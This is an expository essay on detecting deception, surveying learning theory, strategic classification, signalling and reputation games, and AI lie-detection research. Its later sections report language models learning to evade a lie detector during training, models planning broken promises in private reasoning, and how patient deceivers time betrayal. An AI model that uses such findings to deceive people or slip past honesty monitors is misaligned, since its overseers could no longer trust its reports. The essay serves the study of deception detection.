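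The best forecast for every claim is a 50% chance that it is false. If the penalty is the squared error, this forecast receives a penalty of 0.25 per claim. A reckless clerk who is always certain that claims are honest receives a penalty of 0 for each of an honest broker's claims and 1 for each of a dishonest broker's. The latest broker always accounts for more than 90% of all claims so far, so whenever that broker is honest, the clerk's average penalty drops below 0.1 and the best possible forecaster has an average regret of at least 0.15. This keeps happening, so average regret never settles at zero. Garrabrant and colleagues show that no forecaster can avoid the problem if the comparison also includes a clerk who is always certain that claims are false.

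Garrabrant and colleagues compare forecasters on only a few predictions, spaced so far apart that each result comes out before the next prediction counts. In the example, that means one claim per broker, so after seven brokers the clerk has judged 1,111,111 claims but has only seven independent results. They prove that their algorithm eventually matches the best possible forecasts if one forecaster on its list already makes them and every result eventually comes out. This may take an extremely long time, and there is no guarantee if the best forecaster on the list is good but not optimal.

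### Learning from true examples alone

Some detectors have plenty of true statements to learn from but no proven false ones. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether true examples are enough to tell if a language model ever produces false statements. Their detector starts with a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. It receives the real world's true statements one after another and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. To succeed, it must eventually settle on the right verdict. They prove that this is possible only if the detector could also identify the real world from the examples, which it can't do for most lists.

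A simple case shows the difficulty. Suppose that a model produces statements 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and that either all of them are true or only those up to some unknown number. An opponent shows the detector statement 1 over and over. The detector must eventually conclude that the model produces falsehoods, since statement 1 may be the only true one. The opponent then adds statement 2, waits for the same verdict, adds statement 3 and continues in this way. If every statement is in fact true, the detector never stops returning to the wrong verdict. (Karbasi and colleagues use the multiples of an unknown number as their example, but a detector can solve that one, because the number itself is the smallest of its multiples and eventually appears.)

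Labelled false examples remove the problem for any list of worlds that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The detector assumes that the model is accurate until it sees a statement labelled false that the model would produce. If such a statement exists, the detector will eventually see it. The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes, and it requires every label to be correct. The labels also show only whether a statement is false, not whether the speaker meant to deceive.

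### When the feedback is wrong

A single wrong label can make halving discard the perfect rule, but methods based on weights can still work with some wrong labels. Random errors mainly slow learning. In the earlier example, 40% of deceivers and 20% of honest speakers make long pauses. If a random fifth of the labels are wrong and lies and truths are equally common, those figures appear to be 36% and 24%. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 12, so a detector needs nearly three times as many examples to measure it equally well. If a random half of the labels are wrong, as in the bogus feedback psychologists gave some judges, the difference disappears.

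Labels that are wrong in a consistent direction are more dangerous. Suppose that 40% of liars pause for a long time, and that investigators expose 80% of those liars but only 20% of other liars, recording everyone else as honest. About 73% of the recorded liars will have paused for a long time. A larger sample only makes the detector more certain of this wrong figure. Scoring the detector against the same records would hide the problem, because many of the lies it misses are also missing from the records.

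### Labels for deceptive AI

This problem is especially hard for researchers who want to detect deception by AI systems. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that there are not enough examples of AI behaviour that anyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve a goal. To label an example, researchers need to know what the system believes and what it is trying to do, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda identify three ways this can go wrong.

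Apparent deception may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without planning to, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the other players will think. A language model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum.

The model may also be playing a role. One honesty test casts it as a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents and has to tell the president whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely said that everything was secure, but it wrote the answer like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and gaze. This answer would be scored as dishonest, even though a novelist who wrote the same scene wouldn't be lying.

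Finally, the instructions may change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. If the first instruction changed Gemini's belief about its identity, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake.

One way to tell an attempt to deceive from a habit is to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes too. If a dog whines at the door to get into the garden and keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, the whining is probably a habit. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) describes similar tests for AI systems, which compare a model's behaviour when it has more or less reason to deceive. These tests still rely on assumptions about what the model believes in each situation.

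Researchers can also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. A written plan to deceive is fairly clear evidence, but if researchers rely on such plans for their labels, they will record all other deception as honest. Investigators who mostly expose liars with long pauses have the same problem. A detector could get a perfect score by recognising written plans and still miss every lie told without one. Smith and colleagues expect this to matter more as models become able to reason more without writing it down.

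Research in 2026 has addressed part of the problem. *Did you lie?* (2026) tests lie detectors on models trained to lie, after verifying what those models believe. The detectors can do substantially worse on these models than on models instructed to lie, so success at catching instructed lies may not carry over. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compares its own detector with one from *Did you lie?* on models trained to pursue a hidden goal. Both evaluations count a lie only if the model's written reasoning reveals the goal, so they don't measure how well the detectors catch lies when the reasoning doesn't reveal it.

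## What happens when deceivers adapt to the detector?

Once fraudsters find out that an insurance clerk distrusts claims without receipts, they will start enclosing receipts. In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, Ahmadi and colleagues similarly note that people can improve their credit scores by holding several credit cards, although this makes them no more likely to repay a loan. A cue that worked well in past cases can therefore stop working once speakers know someone is using it.

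In the earlier example with pauses, 40% of deceivers and 20% of honest speakers pause for a long time, while 30% of deceivers and 50% of honest speakers answer quickly. The best detector is right 60% of the time. If half of the deceivers who would have paused for a long time learn to answer quickly, the two groups behave identically, accuracy falls to 50%, and more examples won't improve it.

But if all of those deceivers answer quickly, a long pause becomes a sign of honesty. A detector that keeps learning can start to treat quick answers as a sign of deception and get back to 60%. Deceivers are safest when they match honest behaviour exactly, and how closely they can match it depends on which cues they control.

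### One hundred documents

Online strategic classification is a branch of learning theory that sets explicit limits on what speakers can change. It represents every possible appearance, meaning a full set of visible features, as a point in a network. A line between two points means that a speaker who naturally has one appearance can take on the other. Researchers call this network the manipulation graph, and Δ is the largest number of other appearances that any speaker can take on. Each round has four steps:

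1. The detector commits to a rule, which speakers can see.
2. A speaker arrives, honest or deceptive, with a natural appearance.
3. If the rule would reject that appearance, the speaker switches to one within reach that the rule accepts. If there is none, the speaker doesn't change.
4. The detector sees only the final appearance, gives its verdict and then learns whether the speaker was honest.

Honest speakers switch too, since they also want the detector to believe them.

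Ahmadi and colleagues use a star-shaped network to show how much harm disguises can do. Suppose 100 kinds of document could support an insurance claim. Fraudsters can forge 99 of them, but the clerk doesn't know which kind they can't forge. Honest claimants arrive without a document and can obtain any one the clerk asks for. Each fraudster has one forgery, which they can leave out but can't exchange for another. A claim without a document is the centre of the star, with lines to 100 others, so Δ is 100.

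The clerk has 100 candidate rules, each accepting only one kind of document. One rule is perfect because it accepts the unforgeable document, which only honest claimants can get. But an opponent who sees the clerk's current rule can always make it fail.

| Clerk's current rule | Opponent sends | What the clerk learns |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts claims without a document | A fraudster, who leaves out the forgery | Nothing about which kind it was |
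| Rejects every claim | An honest claimant | Nothing, since every candidate rule would have accepted this person |
| Accepts only claims with certain documents | A fraudster with one of those documents | That fraudsters can forge this kind |

Each mistake rules out at most one of the 100 rules, so after 99 mistakes there is still a rule that would have been right every time. This means no deterministic clerk can guarantee fewer than 99 mistakes. If claimants couldn't change their documents, the halving algorithm would make at most six mistakes.

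A clerk who uses halving itself can keep making mistakes forever. At most one rule in 100 accepts any given kind of document, so a clerk who follows the majority rejects everything. The opponent can send the same honest claimant every time, and the clerk will reject them without ever crossing out a rule.

Ahmadi and colleagues' solution is to accept claims much more readily. The clerk accepts an appearance if at least one in Δ + 2 of the remaining rules would accept it. If the speaker turns out to be a deceiver, the clerk crosses out all the rules that accept this appearance. If the clerk rejects an honest speaker, none of the appearances within that speaker's reach had enough support. There are at most Δ + 1 of them, so at least one in Δ + 2 of the rules must reject them all, and the clerk crosses those out. With N rules, this gives

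m ≤ (Δ + 2) ln N

For 1,024 rules and a Δ of 100, the limit is 707 mistakes, compared with ten for halving when nobody can use a disguise. In the document example, the method accepts every kind of document that no fraudster has yet used successfully. It makes at most 99 mistakes, which is the best possible limit.

The situation is worse when no rule is perfect, because the opponent can repeat the moves in the table indefinitely. The clerk is wrong on every move, while at most one of the 100 rules is wrong. After 10,000 rounds, the clerk has made 10,000 mistakes and the rules have made at most 10,000 in total, so the best rule has made at most 100.

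### Announcing a random rule

A detector can usually protect itself from an opponent by choosing its verdict at random and keeping the choice secret, but secrecy is a mistake when speakers can disguise themselves. Ahmadi and colleagues compare two versions of the problem. In both, the opponent knows the detector's probabilities and picks the next speaker before the detector makes its random choice.

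In the first version, the speaker also has to act before that choice, knowing only how likely the detector is to accept each appearance. The opponent can exploit this against the clerk. If a claim without a document has at least a 50% chance of success, the opponent sends a fraudster who can leave out the forgery. If a claim with some document has at least a 50% chance, the opponent sends a fraudster who has that document. Otherwise, the opponent sends an honest claimant, whose chance is below 50% whatever they present. Over 10,000 rounds, the clerk makes at least 5,000 mistakes on average, while the best rule makes at most 100. Regret is linear, meaning it grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If switching appearance reduces the speaker's payoff, the clerk may still be wrong about a quarter of the time.

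In the second version, the clerk makes the random choice first and announces it, for example by picking one of the 100 kinds of document each morning and asking for that. Honest claimants can go and get it, but a fraudster the opponent chose before the announcement has only a 1% chance of holding the right forgery.

The detector also accepts everyone in a few randomly chosen rounds to learn which rule is best. Nobody needs a disguise in those rounds, so the detector observes natural appearances and can calculate how every rule would have performed. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that regret then grows no faster than T^(2/3) (ln N)^(1/3) over T rounds if the opponent fixes the sequence of speakers in advance. If the opponent instead reacts as the rounds proceed, regret grows roughly as T^(3/4). Both rates are slower than linear, so the number of extra errors per round shrinks towards zero.

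If fraudsters can read the morning's announcement before deciding whether to file a claim, only those with the right forgery will file, and the clerk will do no better than one whose rule is completely predictable.

### How many mistakes are unavoidable?

The number of possible disguises only roughly measures how hard it is for the detector to learn. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang, 2024) gives an exact measure, based on a new kind of mistake tree. For each case, the tree has one branch for an honest speaker whom the detector rejects and one for each appearance that might get a deceiver accepted, rather than just two branches. The depth of the deepest such tree is the lowest limit on mistakes that a deterministic detector can guarantee when one of its rules is perfect.

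This number can be far below Δ. If there are infinitely many appearances and every speaker can take on any of them, Δ is infinite but the dimension is 1. A rule that accepts at least one appearance therefore accepts everyone, so a perfect rule can exist only if all speakers are honest or all are deceptive, and a single mistake shows which. If some speakers are honest and others are not, every rule on the list is poor, so low regret does not show that the detector is accurate.

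The dimension is 99 for the 100 documents, but the same paper shows that a randomised detector can do far better. The clerk asks each fraudster for a random document from those not yet crossed off. The first fraudster has a 1% chance of getting through. A fraudster with the wrong forgery gains nothing by hiding it, so the clerk sees it and can cross off that kind even without making a mistake. The next fraudster has a 1/99 chance, the one after that 1/98, and so on. These chances add up to an average of about four mistakes.

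Randomness doesn't always help this much. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) constructs a problem that is hard for every detector. It is like a clerk facing a gang that can forge 99 of the 100 kinds of document and files one claim after another. Whatever the clerk asks for, the gang almost certainly has it, and each success shows only that fraudsters can forge that one kind. A clerk who tries the documents in random order accepts an average of 49.5 false claims before asking for the one the gang can't forge. The construction also includes other speakers so that the detector can't avoid mistakes by rejecting everyone.

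Let d be the ordinary Littlestone dimension of the list. Hutton and colleagues prove that when the number of rounds exceeds dΔ², any detector makes at least on the order of dΔ mistakes in the worst case, even if it uses randomness. With d = 1 and Δ = 100, this bound applies after 10,000 rounds. Randomness is more useful over shorter periods. A detector that usually picks a surviving rule at random, and occasionally accepts everyone, makes at most about 2√(T ln N) mistakes on average, however many disguises there are. With 1,000 kinds of document and 10,000 claims, this limit is about 520 mistakes, while an opponent can force a predictable clerk to make 999.

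When no rule is perfect, Hutton and colleagues reduce regret to the order of √(T ln N), the same rate as when nobody can use a disguise. Their method learns both from rounds in which it accepts everyone and from rejected speakers. A rejected speaker had no useful disguise, so the detector must have seen the speaker's natural appearance. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the detector makes about 100 extra errors over 10,000 rounds, compared with 1,000 at the earlier rate of T^(3/4).

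All these methods require knowledge of which disguises are possible. In the deterministic method, the assumed set can safely include disguises that aren't possible, but this makes Δ larger. With no knowledge of the possible disguises, the number of mistakes may grow in proportion to the number of candidate rules, according to work by Shao and colleagues that Hutton and colleagues cite.

### Lies that leak evidence

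A disguise in these models is flawless, but real lies may leave traces. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, study lies that do. In their signalling game, a speaker knows which of two things is true and can say either, and a listener decides which to believe. An alarm goes off for a fraction H of lies (the hit rate) and a fraction F of true statements (the false alarm rate). The listener wants to reach the right answer, and the speaker wants the listener to reach the wrong one. Pawlick and colleagues look for equilibria, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

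If one answer is much more likely from the start, the listener does best to assume it and ignore both the message and the alarm. Otherwise the alarm matters. Suppose that both kinds of error are equally bad for the listener, and that the alarm goes off for 90% of lies (H) and 30% of true statements (F). In equilibrium, the listener believes every statement that doesn't set off the alarm and disbelieves five out of six that do. The listener then accepts 75% of true statements (the 70% without an alarm and a sixth of the other 30%) and rejects 75% of lies (five sixths of 90%). At these rates, the speaker gains nothing by lying more or less often.

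In the same equilibrium, the speaker lies 25% of the time. The listener is willing to believe some statements that set off the alarm and disbelieve others only if half of all alarms come from lies. A lie is three times as likely as a true statement to set off the alarm, so the speaker must tell three truths for every lie.

A more cautious alarm makes the speaker much less honest. If H is 70% and F is 10%, the difference is still 60 points, but the speaker tells the truth only 25% of the time. The listener is still right 75% of the time because, in equilibrium, the listener knows that most statements are lies and takes that into account. An alarm with an H of 80% and an F of 20% would make the listener right 80% of the time.

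Pawlick and colleagues prove the first result more generally, showing that alarms that prioritize a high hit rate over few false alarms lead to more truthful statements. Their numerical experiments also suggest that listeners do best when the alarm makes both kinds of error equally often. A designer may therefore have to choose between more honest speakers and more accurate verdicts.

A better detector can benefit the deceiver. In one example, a company disguises decoy computers as real ones to fool an attacker. If only 10% of the computers are decoys and the attacker can barely recognise them, the attacker's best policy is to attack everything. An attacker with a good detector acts on its warnings and leaves some computers alone, including some real ones. This benefits the company because an attack on a real computer harms it far more than a decoy that fools nobody. When 40% of the computers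 are decoys, however, the company does best if the attacker's detector is poor.

### Training language models with a lie detector

The signalling game assumes that H and F never change, so speakers can choose how often to lie but can't learn to tell lies that the alarm misses. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained language models with the help of a lie detector and measured whether the models became honest or learned to evade the detector.

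Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful reply and a deceptive one. They used 5% of the examples to train a detector to recognise deception from a language model's internal activity. Simulated reviewers then compared the replies in the remaining conversations. If the detector flagged a lie, a careful reviewer saw it and strongly preferred the truth, but if the detector missed it, a cheaper reviewer usually preferred the lie. To represent these preferences, the researchers scored an undetected lie 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1, and they trained models to give replies that the reviewers would like. Cundy stresses in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* (2025) that the detector affected only the reviewers' choices and never directly scored a model's replies during training.

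An ordinary lie scores 2 − 3H on average, where H is the detector's hit rate. That is less than the score for the truth whenever H is above one third. Every detector in the table below had a hit rate well above one third, so a model that couldn't adapt would have scored best by being honest.

| Detector's hit rate | Exploration during training | Deceptive replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | High | 8% |
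| 57% | High | 93% |
| 82% | Low | 15% |

Before this training, the model gave deceptive replies 22% of the time. Training with the best detector therefore made it more honest, while training with the worst made it lie almost constantly.

Exploration means the model tries several of its own replies to each question and learns from their scores, so it can discover which lies go undetected. With high exploration, the model switched abruptly from honesty to deception at a hit rate between 60% and 75%, depending on the set-up. With low exploration, the model learned only from existing replies. Deception then rose gradually as the detector got worse, and stayed below 25% at realistic hit rates.

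Deception also depended on how closely training kept the model to an honest earlier version of itself. Training methods of this kind usually penalize drift from an earlier version. With high exploration and a hit rate of about 70%, a strong penalty reduced deception towards zero, but with a weak one about 90% of replies were undetected lies. The strength of the penalty mattered much less at a hit rate of about 90%.

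Increasing this detector's false alarm rate from 0.1% to 1% raised its hit rate from about 68% to 91%. That trade-off favours honesty here, as in the signalling game. But false alarms may also reveal information about the detector. In a preliminary test, the researchers penalised every flagged reply without carefully reviewing it, and one model trained with a detector that had a 95% hit rate became much more deceptive than expected.

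A detector may need to catch a larger share of lies when the deceiver learns more effectively. When Cundy and Gleave gave the training process more precise information about which lies had gone undetected, the detector needed a higher hit rate to keep the model honest. They found no clear trend with model size, but the largest model they trained had only 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They also used a single dataset, and counted a reply as deceptive only if it contradicted information given earlier in the conversation.

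The detector in this experiment stayed the same while the model learned, so a detector that also learns might do better. It would still have some evidence of deception to use. Almost all the replies from the model that lied 93% of the time fell below the detector's threshold, but many scored well above truthful replies. A lower threshold would have caught more of these lies but also flagged more truthful replies. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate detector out of training and using it to check whether the model has adapted to the first.

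## Can a patient deceiver earn trust and betray it when it matters most?

A deceiver can build a genuine record of honesty and then exploit it. During the Second World War, German counter-intelligence captured radio operators of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and kept their transmitters running. The Germans sent Moscow accurate and sometimes important information, presumably so that Moscow would believe a false report at a decisive moment. Checking the early reports would not have exposed the deception, since they were true. The plan didn't quite work, because the network's captured leader, Leopold Trepper, got a warning out.

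### Friends and enemies

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a patient deceiver of this kind. As *Honestly Dishonest* summarises the model, the speaker is either a friend, who wants what the detector wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The detector doesn't know which and can judge only by the speaker's record. Enemies therefore have a reason to tell the truth for a while. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, describe such partnerships as lasting "until someone cashes in".

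Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, use a version of the game simple enough to calculate. In each round, the speaker knows whether a hidden number is 0 or 1 and reports it, truthfully or not. The detector estimates the chance q that the report is false, then learns whether it was. The detector loses q² times the round's stake if the report was true and (1 − q)² times the stake if it was false. The speaker is either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who gains whatever the detector loses. A single lie exposes an enemy, and from then on the detector does best to ignore the reports and answer 50%, losing a quarter of the stake each round.

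Suppose there are only two rounds, with stakes of 1 and w, and half of all speakers are enemies. An enemy's total gain is

- (1 − q₁)² + w/4 from lying in the first round
- q₁² + w(1 − q₂)² from waiting and lying in the second.

In equilibrium, some enemies lie early and others wait, in proportions that make the two plans work equally well. If every enemy waited, detectors would believe everything in the first round, so lying early would work better. Waiting would work better if every enemy lied early, because detectors would then trust anyone with a clean record.

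| Stake in round 2 | Enemies who wait | Chance of a lie in round 2 after a true report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 24% |
| 5 | 63% | 39% |
| 10 | 75% | 43% |
| 100 | 96% | 49% |

A clean record is a weaker reason for trust when the second round matters more. The chance of a lie never exceeds 50%, however high the stakes, because a detector who expected a lie would believe the opposite of each report, and an enemy would then do better to tell the truth.

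Trust also affects when enemies lie. If 80% of speakers are friends and the second stake is 5, all enemies wait until round 2 to lie, because detectors will still mostly believe a speaker with a clean record. Mistake bounds don't protect against this, since they count the lie in round 2 as one mistake whatever the stake.

### Twenty rounds in Paris

Ettinger and Jehiel ran the game with students in Paris. Each speaker stayed with one detector for 20 rounds, and the fifth round counted five times as much as any other. Everyone knew this in advance. Each session had ten detectors, eight human speakers and two machine speakers that always told the truth. The group played the whole game five times, with new partners each time. Each report was only a 0 or a 1 on a screen, so detectors had no voice or manner to judge.

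The human speakers earned more when the detector was further from the truth. They had to tell 9, 10 or 11 lies over the 20 rounds but could choose when to tell them. Detectors knew that one speaker in five was an honest machine and that the others lied about half the time. In the baseline version, the detectors did not know that the human speakers profited from misleading them.

About 28% of the human speakers told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth, twice the 14% that the standard equilibrium predicts. These patient liars earned an average of 362 points over the first five rounds, compared with 297 for speakers who lied sooner. In the equilibrium, both groups would earn the same.

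Once detectors had seen a lie, they gave later reports almost no weight. Among those who had seen none, the average estimate of the chance of a lie fell from 32% in the first round to just over 28% in the fifth. Compared with how often speakers actually lied, detectors were too suspicious of clean records in the ordinary rounds and too trusting of them in the round that mattered most.

Of the detectors who reached the fifth round without seeing a lie, 59% had grown steadily more trusting and stayed trusting in that round. Only 24% grew more trusting at first and then became cautious in the fifth. The trusting group's expected earnings over five rounds were 627 points, against 701 for the cautious group. The trusting detectors would have done better by ignoring the speaker and answering 50% every time, which would have earned them 675 points.

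Ettinger and Jehiel also changed the rules in several ways.

| Version of the game | Speakers who waited, then lied in round 5 | Equilibrium prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 28% | 14% |
| Speakers may lie as often as they like | 28% | 14% |
| Only 10% of speakers are honest machines | 25% | 8% |
| Round 5 counts ten times as much | 19% | 18% |
| Detectors know that speakers profit from errors | 21% | 14% |
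| Game ends after round 5 | 5% | 14% |

The match in the fourth row is misleading. Patient liars in that version earned 675 points and the others earned 403, a gap that could not persist in equilibrium. Raising the stake should also have made waiting more common than in the baseline, but waiting was less common.

### What a clean record is worth

Out of 1,000 speakers in the baseline game, 200 are honest machines and 800 are malevolent. If 28% of the malevolent speakers wait for the fifth round, 224 of them still have a clean record when it arrives. The chance that a speaker with a clean record is about to lie is therefore

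224 / (200 + 224) = 53%

Almost no malevolent speaker stayed truthful through the fifth round, and any who did would lower the chance of a lie only slightly. The detectors' average estimate was little more than half that chance. The chance was even higher, at 69%, when only 10% of speakers were honest and 25% of the rest waited to lie.

Four true reports lower the chance that the speaker is malevolent from 80% to 53%, but only because impatient deceivers lie early and are exposed. A patient deceiver tells the truth in the early rounds as reliably as an honest speaker, so a listener can't use those reports to tell them apart. If the heavy round came after 400 true reports instead of four, and the same 224 speakers were willing to wait that long, the chance of a lie would still be 53%.

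### Why so many detectors were fooled

Ettinger and Jehiel explain this by proposing that most people reason in coarse categories. A coarse detector knows that human speakers lie half the time overall and assumes that this holds in every round. A malevolent speaker would then have only a one in 16 chance of telling the truth four times in a row. Of the 800 malevolent speakers, 50 would still have a clean record, as would the 200 honest ones, and 25 of those 50 would lie in the next round. The detector therefore puts the chance of a lie at 25 in 250, or 10%.

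| Round | Chance of a lie after a clean record, standard equilibrium | Coarse detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 40% |
| 2 | 31% | 33% |
| 3 | 20% | 25% |
| 4 | 8% | 17% |
| 5 (counts five times) | 35% | 10% |

The coarse detector applies Bayes' theorem correctly and starts from an accurate overall lie rate, but it ignores the timing of lies. Any detector that learns only from how often a speaker has lied makes the same mistake.

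In this account, three quarters of speakers are coarse too. They don't see that today's report affects tomorrow's trust, so they lie at random, and one in 32 of them produces the patient pattern by chance. The remaining quarter understand the game and wait deliberately. So 27% of all speakers should show the pattern, close to the 28% observed. Ettinger and Jehiel chose the figure of one quarter to fit the speakers' behaviour, so this agreement proves little. More impressively, the same figure matches the share of cautious detectors (24%) and changes little when the stakes or the proportion of honest machines change.

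In some sessions, detectors also estimated the probability that the speaker was a machine. Trusting detectors raised their estimates steadily through the fifth round, as if it were no different from the fourth. Cautious detectors raised theirs sharply only after the speaker told the truth in the fifth. The two groups therefore differed in how they interpreted the speaker's record, not only in how careful they were with a large stake.

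A rival theory, that people reason a fixed number of steps ahead, also predicts patient lying. But it implies that some detectors would put the chance of a lie in the fifth round at about 80% and that some speakers would outwit them by staying truthful, and neither pattern appeared. Coarse reasoning, however, can't explain why patient lying almost disappeared when the game ended after the fifth round, and Ettinger and Jehiel acknowledge that they have no good explanation for this.

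### Learning from betrayal

Playing the game repeatedly did not improve detectors as a group. In a larger set of 500 baseline games, 56% of detectors showed the trusting pattern in the first two games, and the same share did in the fifth. In the last two games, however, 30% of detectors who had met a patient liar became cautious in the heavy round, compared with 3% of those who had never met one.

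Detectors learned faster when they knew what the speakers wanted. In the first two games with this information, patient lying earned 386 points, compared with 278 for other approaches. In the last three, it earned 285 points, compared with 298, and the difference was not significant. Knowing the speaker's motive probably helped detectors see a betrayal as a tactic rather than bad luck.

They had learned a pattern that they could apply to new partners. They would not have learned it in time from the 20 rounds with one speaker, because a patient liar first shows it in the round where it does the most damage. Outside the laboratory, inexperienced people also keep arriving, so the tactic may always work on someone.

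### Starting with small stakes

If a deceiver will lie sooner or later, the detector wants the lie to come when little is at stake. A trial period of small deals followed by large ones doesn't ensure this, because a deceiver who knows the plan will behave well until the trial ends. The stakes have to rise slowly enough that the deceiver is no better off waiting.

Suppose that one lie ends all trust, that it gains the deceiver the current stake, and that there is a 10% chance before each new round that the relationship ends anyway. If the deceiver loses nothing by telling the truth, waiting is better whenever the next stake is more than about 11% larger. If stakes rise by 10% a round, the deceiver does best to lie immediately. But at that rate stakes take 49 rounds to grow from 1 to 100, and in that time an honest pair do only 22% of the business they could have done with stakes of 100 in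 every round. Fewer than one relationship in 100 would last that long.

Stakes can rise much faster if the deceiver wants to harm the detector and so loses by telling the truth. If each truth loses the deceiver as much as a lie would gain, stakes can double every round without making it worthwhile to wait before lying, and they reach 100 after seven rounds. Starting with small stakes is therefore a better defence against an enemy who wants to do harm than against a swindler who doesn't mind being helpful.

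In *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020), the person receiving advice may have a hidden motive. An adviser wants each decision to match the facts, but the client may secretly prefer something else and use accurate advice to get it. When the possible bias b is large, the best arrangement for both sides multiplies the stakes by 4b² each round. With a bias of 1 and ten rounds, three quarters of the total stakes fall in the last round, when there is still a 50% chance that the client will act against the adviser's wishes. The rising stakes keep the two communicating but don't screen out every biased client. When b is below ½, the stakes should shrink over time instead.

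Experiments provide some support for starting small, though they used games of cooperation rather than communication. Atakan and colleagues cite Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) and a later study in which players who could set the stakes chose to begin with low ones.

### Hiding the round that matters

A deceiver can save a lie for the most important round only if they know which round that is. If the heavy round in the Paris game could be any of the 20 and nobody finds out which until the end, the average stake is the same in every round, and a speaker facing a coarse detector does best to lie at once. Lying at once earns the speaker about 613 points over the whole game, compared with 816 for patient lying when everyone knows that round 5 is the heavy one. A detector who ignores the speaker loses 600 points in either case.

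Hiding the round barely helps detectors who already reason as the standard equilibrium assumes. A malevolent speaker would earn 609 points from them instead of 613. Almost all of the benefit goes to people who wouldn't have expected the betrayal.

This defence is hard to arrange outside a game, because important decisions are usually easy to recognise. An employer can slip a few checks into routine work, but a request to move a company's savings is obviously important. To hide such a request, the detector would need many harmless ones that look just like it. The detector also gives up the chance to take special care in the most important round, so every round needs the same precautions as that one.

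### Penalties that last

A detector can also threaten never to believe a speaker again after one lie. The threat deters lying only to the extent that the speaker values being believed later, so it has no effect in the last round and may be too weak in a round with very high stakes.

The threat to punish a lie may not be credible either. After a lie, both sides often benefit from starting afresh, and a speaker who expects forgiveness has less to fear from lying. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, study an adviser and a decision-maker who communicate repeatedly and disagree about at least some decisions. If threats are unbreakable, the decision-maker can achieve the best possible result. If the two can renegotiate, they cannot sustain any outcome close to that one. They end up with a compromise in which either the adviser is not fully truthful, or the adviser tells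 the truth and the decision-maker doesn't take full advantage of it.

Permanent distrust also punishes honest mistakes. If an honest speaker is wrong 2% of the time, 64% of honest speakers will make at least one false statement in 50 rounds and lose the detector's trust forever. A detector that allows for errors avoids this but lets deceivers pass off lies as mistakes. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to insiders and financial gurus whose private information is sometimes wrong. Since a false forecast may be an honest error, an opportunist can mislead investors repeatedly without being fully found out.

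### When reputation keeps people honest

Sobel's enemies want trust only so that they can abuse it. Many speakers also profit from the trust itself, as a broker does who earns commission for as long as clients follow the advice. Let G be the gain from a lie, V the value of remaining trusted and f the chance that the lie comes to light. The speaker does better to stay honest when

G ≤ f × V

Suppose a trusted broker earns 1 a month from a client, who has a 5% chance of leaving each month for reasons unrelated to lying. The expected future commission is 19. If the client always discovers lies and leaves, a lie that gains the broker 5 isn't worth telling. If the client discovers only one lie in ten, the expected loss is 1.9 and the same lie is profitable. A lie that gains 50 is profitable even if discovery is certain. Concern for reputation can therefore prevent everyday lies and still fail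 to prevent a lie when the stakes are highest.

Where reputation does work, repetition reduces lying but doesn't improve d′, the client's ability to recognise lies. The client hears fewer falsehoods and makes fewer mistakes, but gets no examples of lies to learn from. Better detection still helps deter lying, because catching more lies raises f and so gives speakers more reason to be honest.

Patient speakers may even be more honest than their own scruples would make them. Pei (2023) studies speakers who differ in how averse they are to lying, which listeners can't observe. Patient speakers imitate those who are more averse, because listeners find such people more trustworthy. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, consider someone who deals with a series of short-term partners and announces an intended action each time. This player can build a reputation for keeping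 promises, whatever the promised action is.

Language models in repeated games give mixed evidence of this effect. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five models play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each model wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group and then chose what to do. Afterwards, it saw everyone's choices and rated its trust in the others. In one game, diners split a restaurant bill equally, which tempts each to order something expensive.

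| Model and game | Broken announcements, first round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, splitting a bill | 100% | 6% in the second, then 12–28% |
| GPT-5.2, contributing to a shared fund | 97–100% | 1% by the ninth |
| GPT-5.2, splitting a bill | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| GPT-5.2, waiting for someone else to volunteer | 10% | 33–38% from the fifth |

The first two rows look like an effect of reputation, but Shi and colleagues caution that the models may have been following habits triggered by the prompt's wording. The last row shows the opposite, perhaps because GPT-5.2 learned that others would volunteer.

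Where models broke their announcements most often, more than 90% of the broken announcements were already in the private plan. This shows that models can plan a lie within a round, but not that they would stay honest for several rounds to prepare one, since none of the games had a higher-stakes round to wait for. Some broken announcements weren't selfish. When splitting a bill, Llama 4 Maverick nearly always announced an expensive order and then chose a cheap one, which left the whole group better off than if everyone had kept their word.

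## How does the detector's own update rule limit it?

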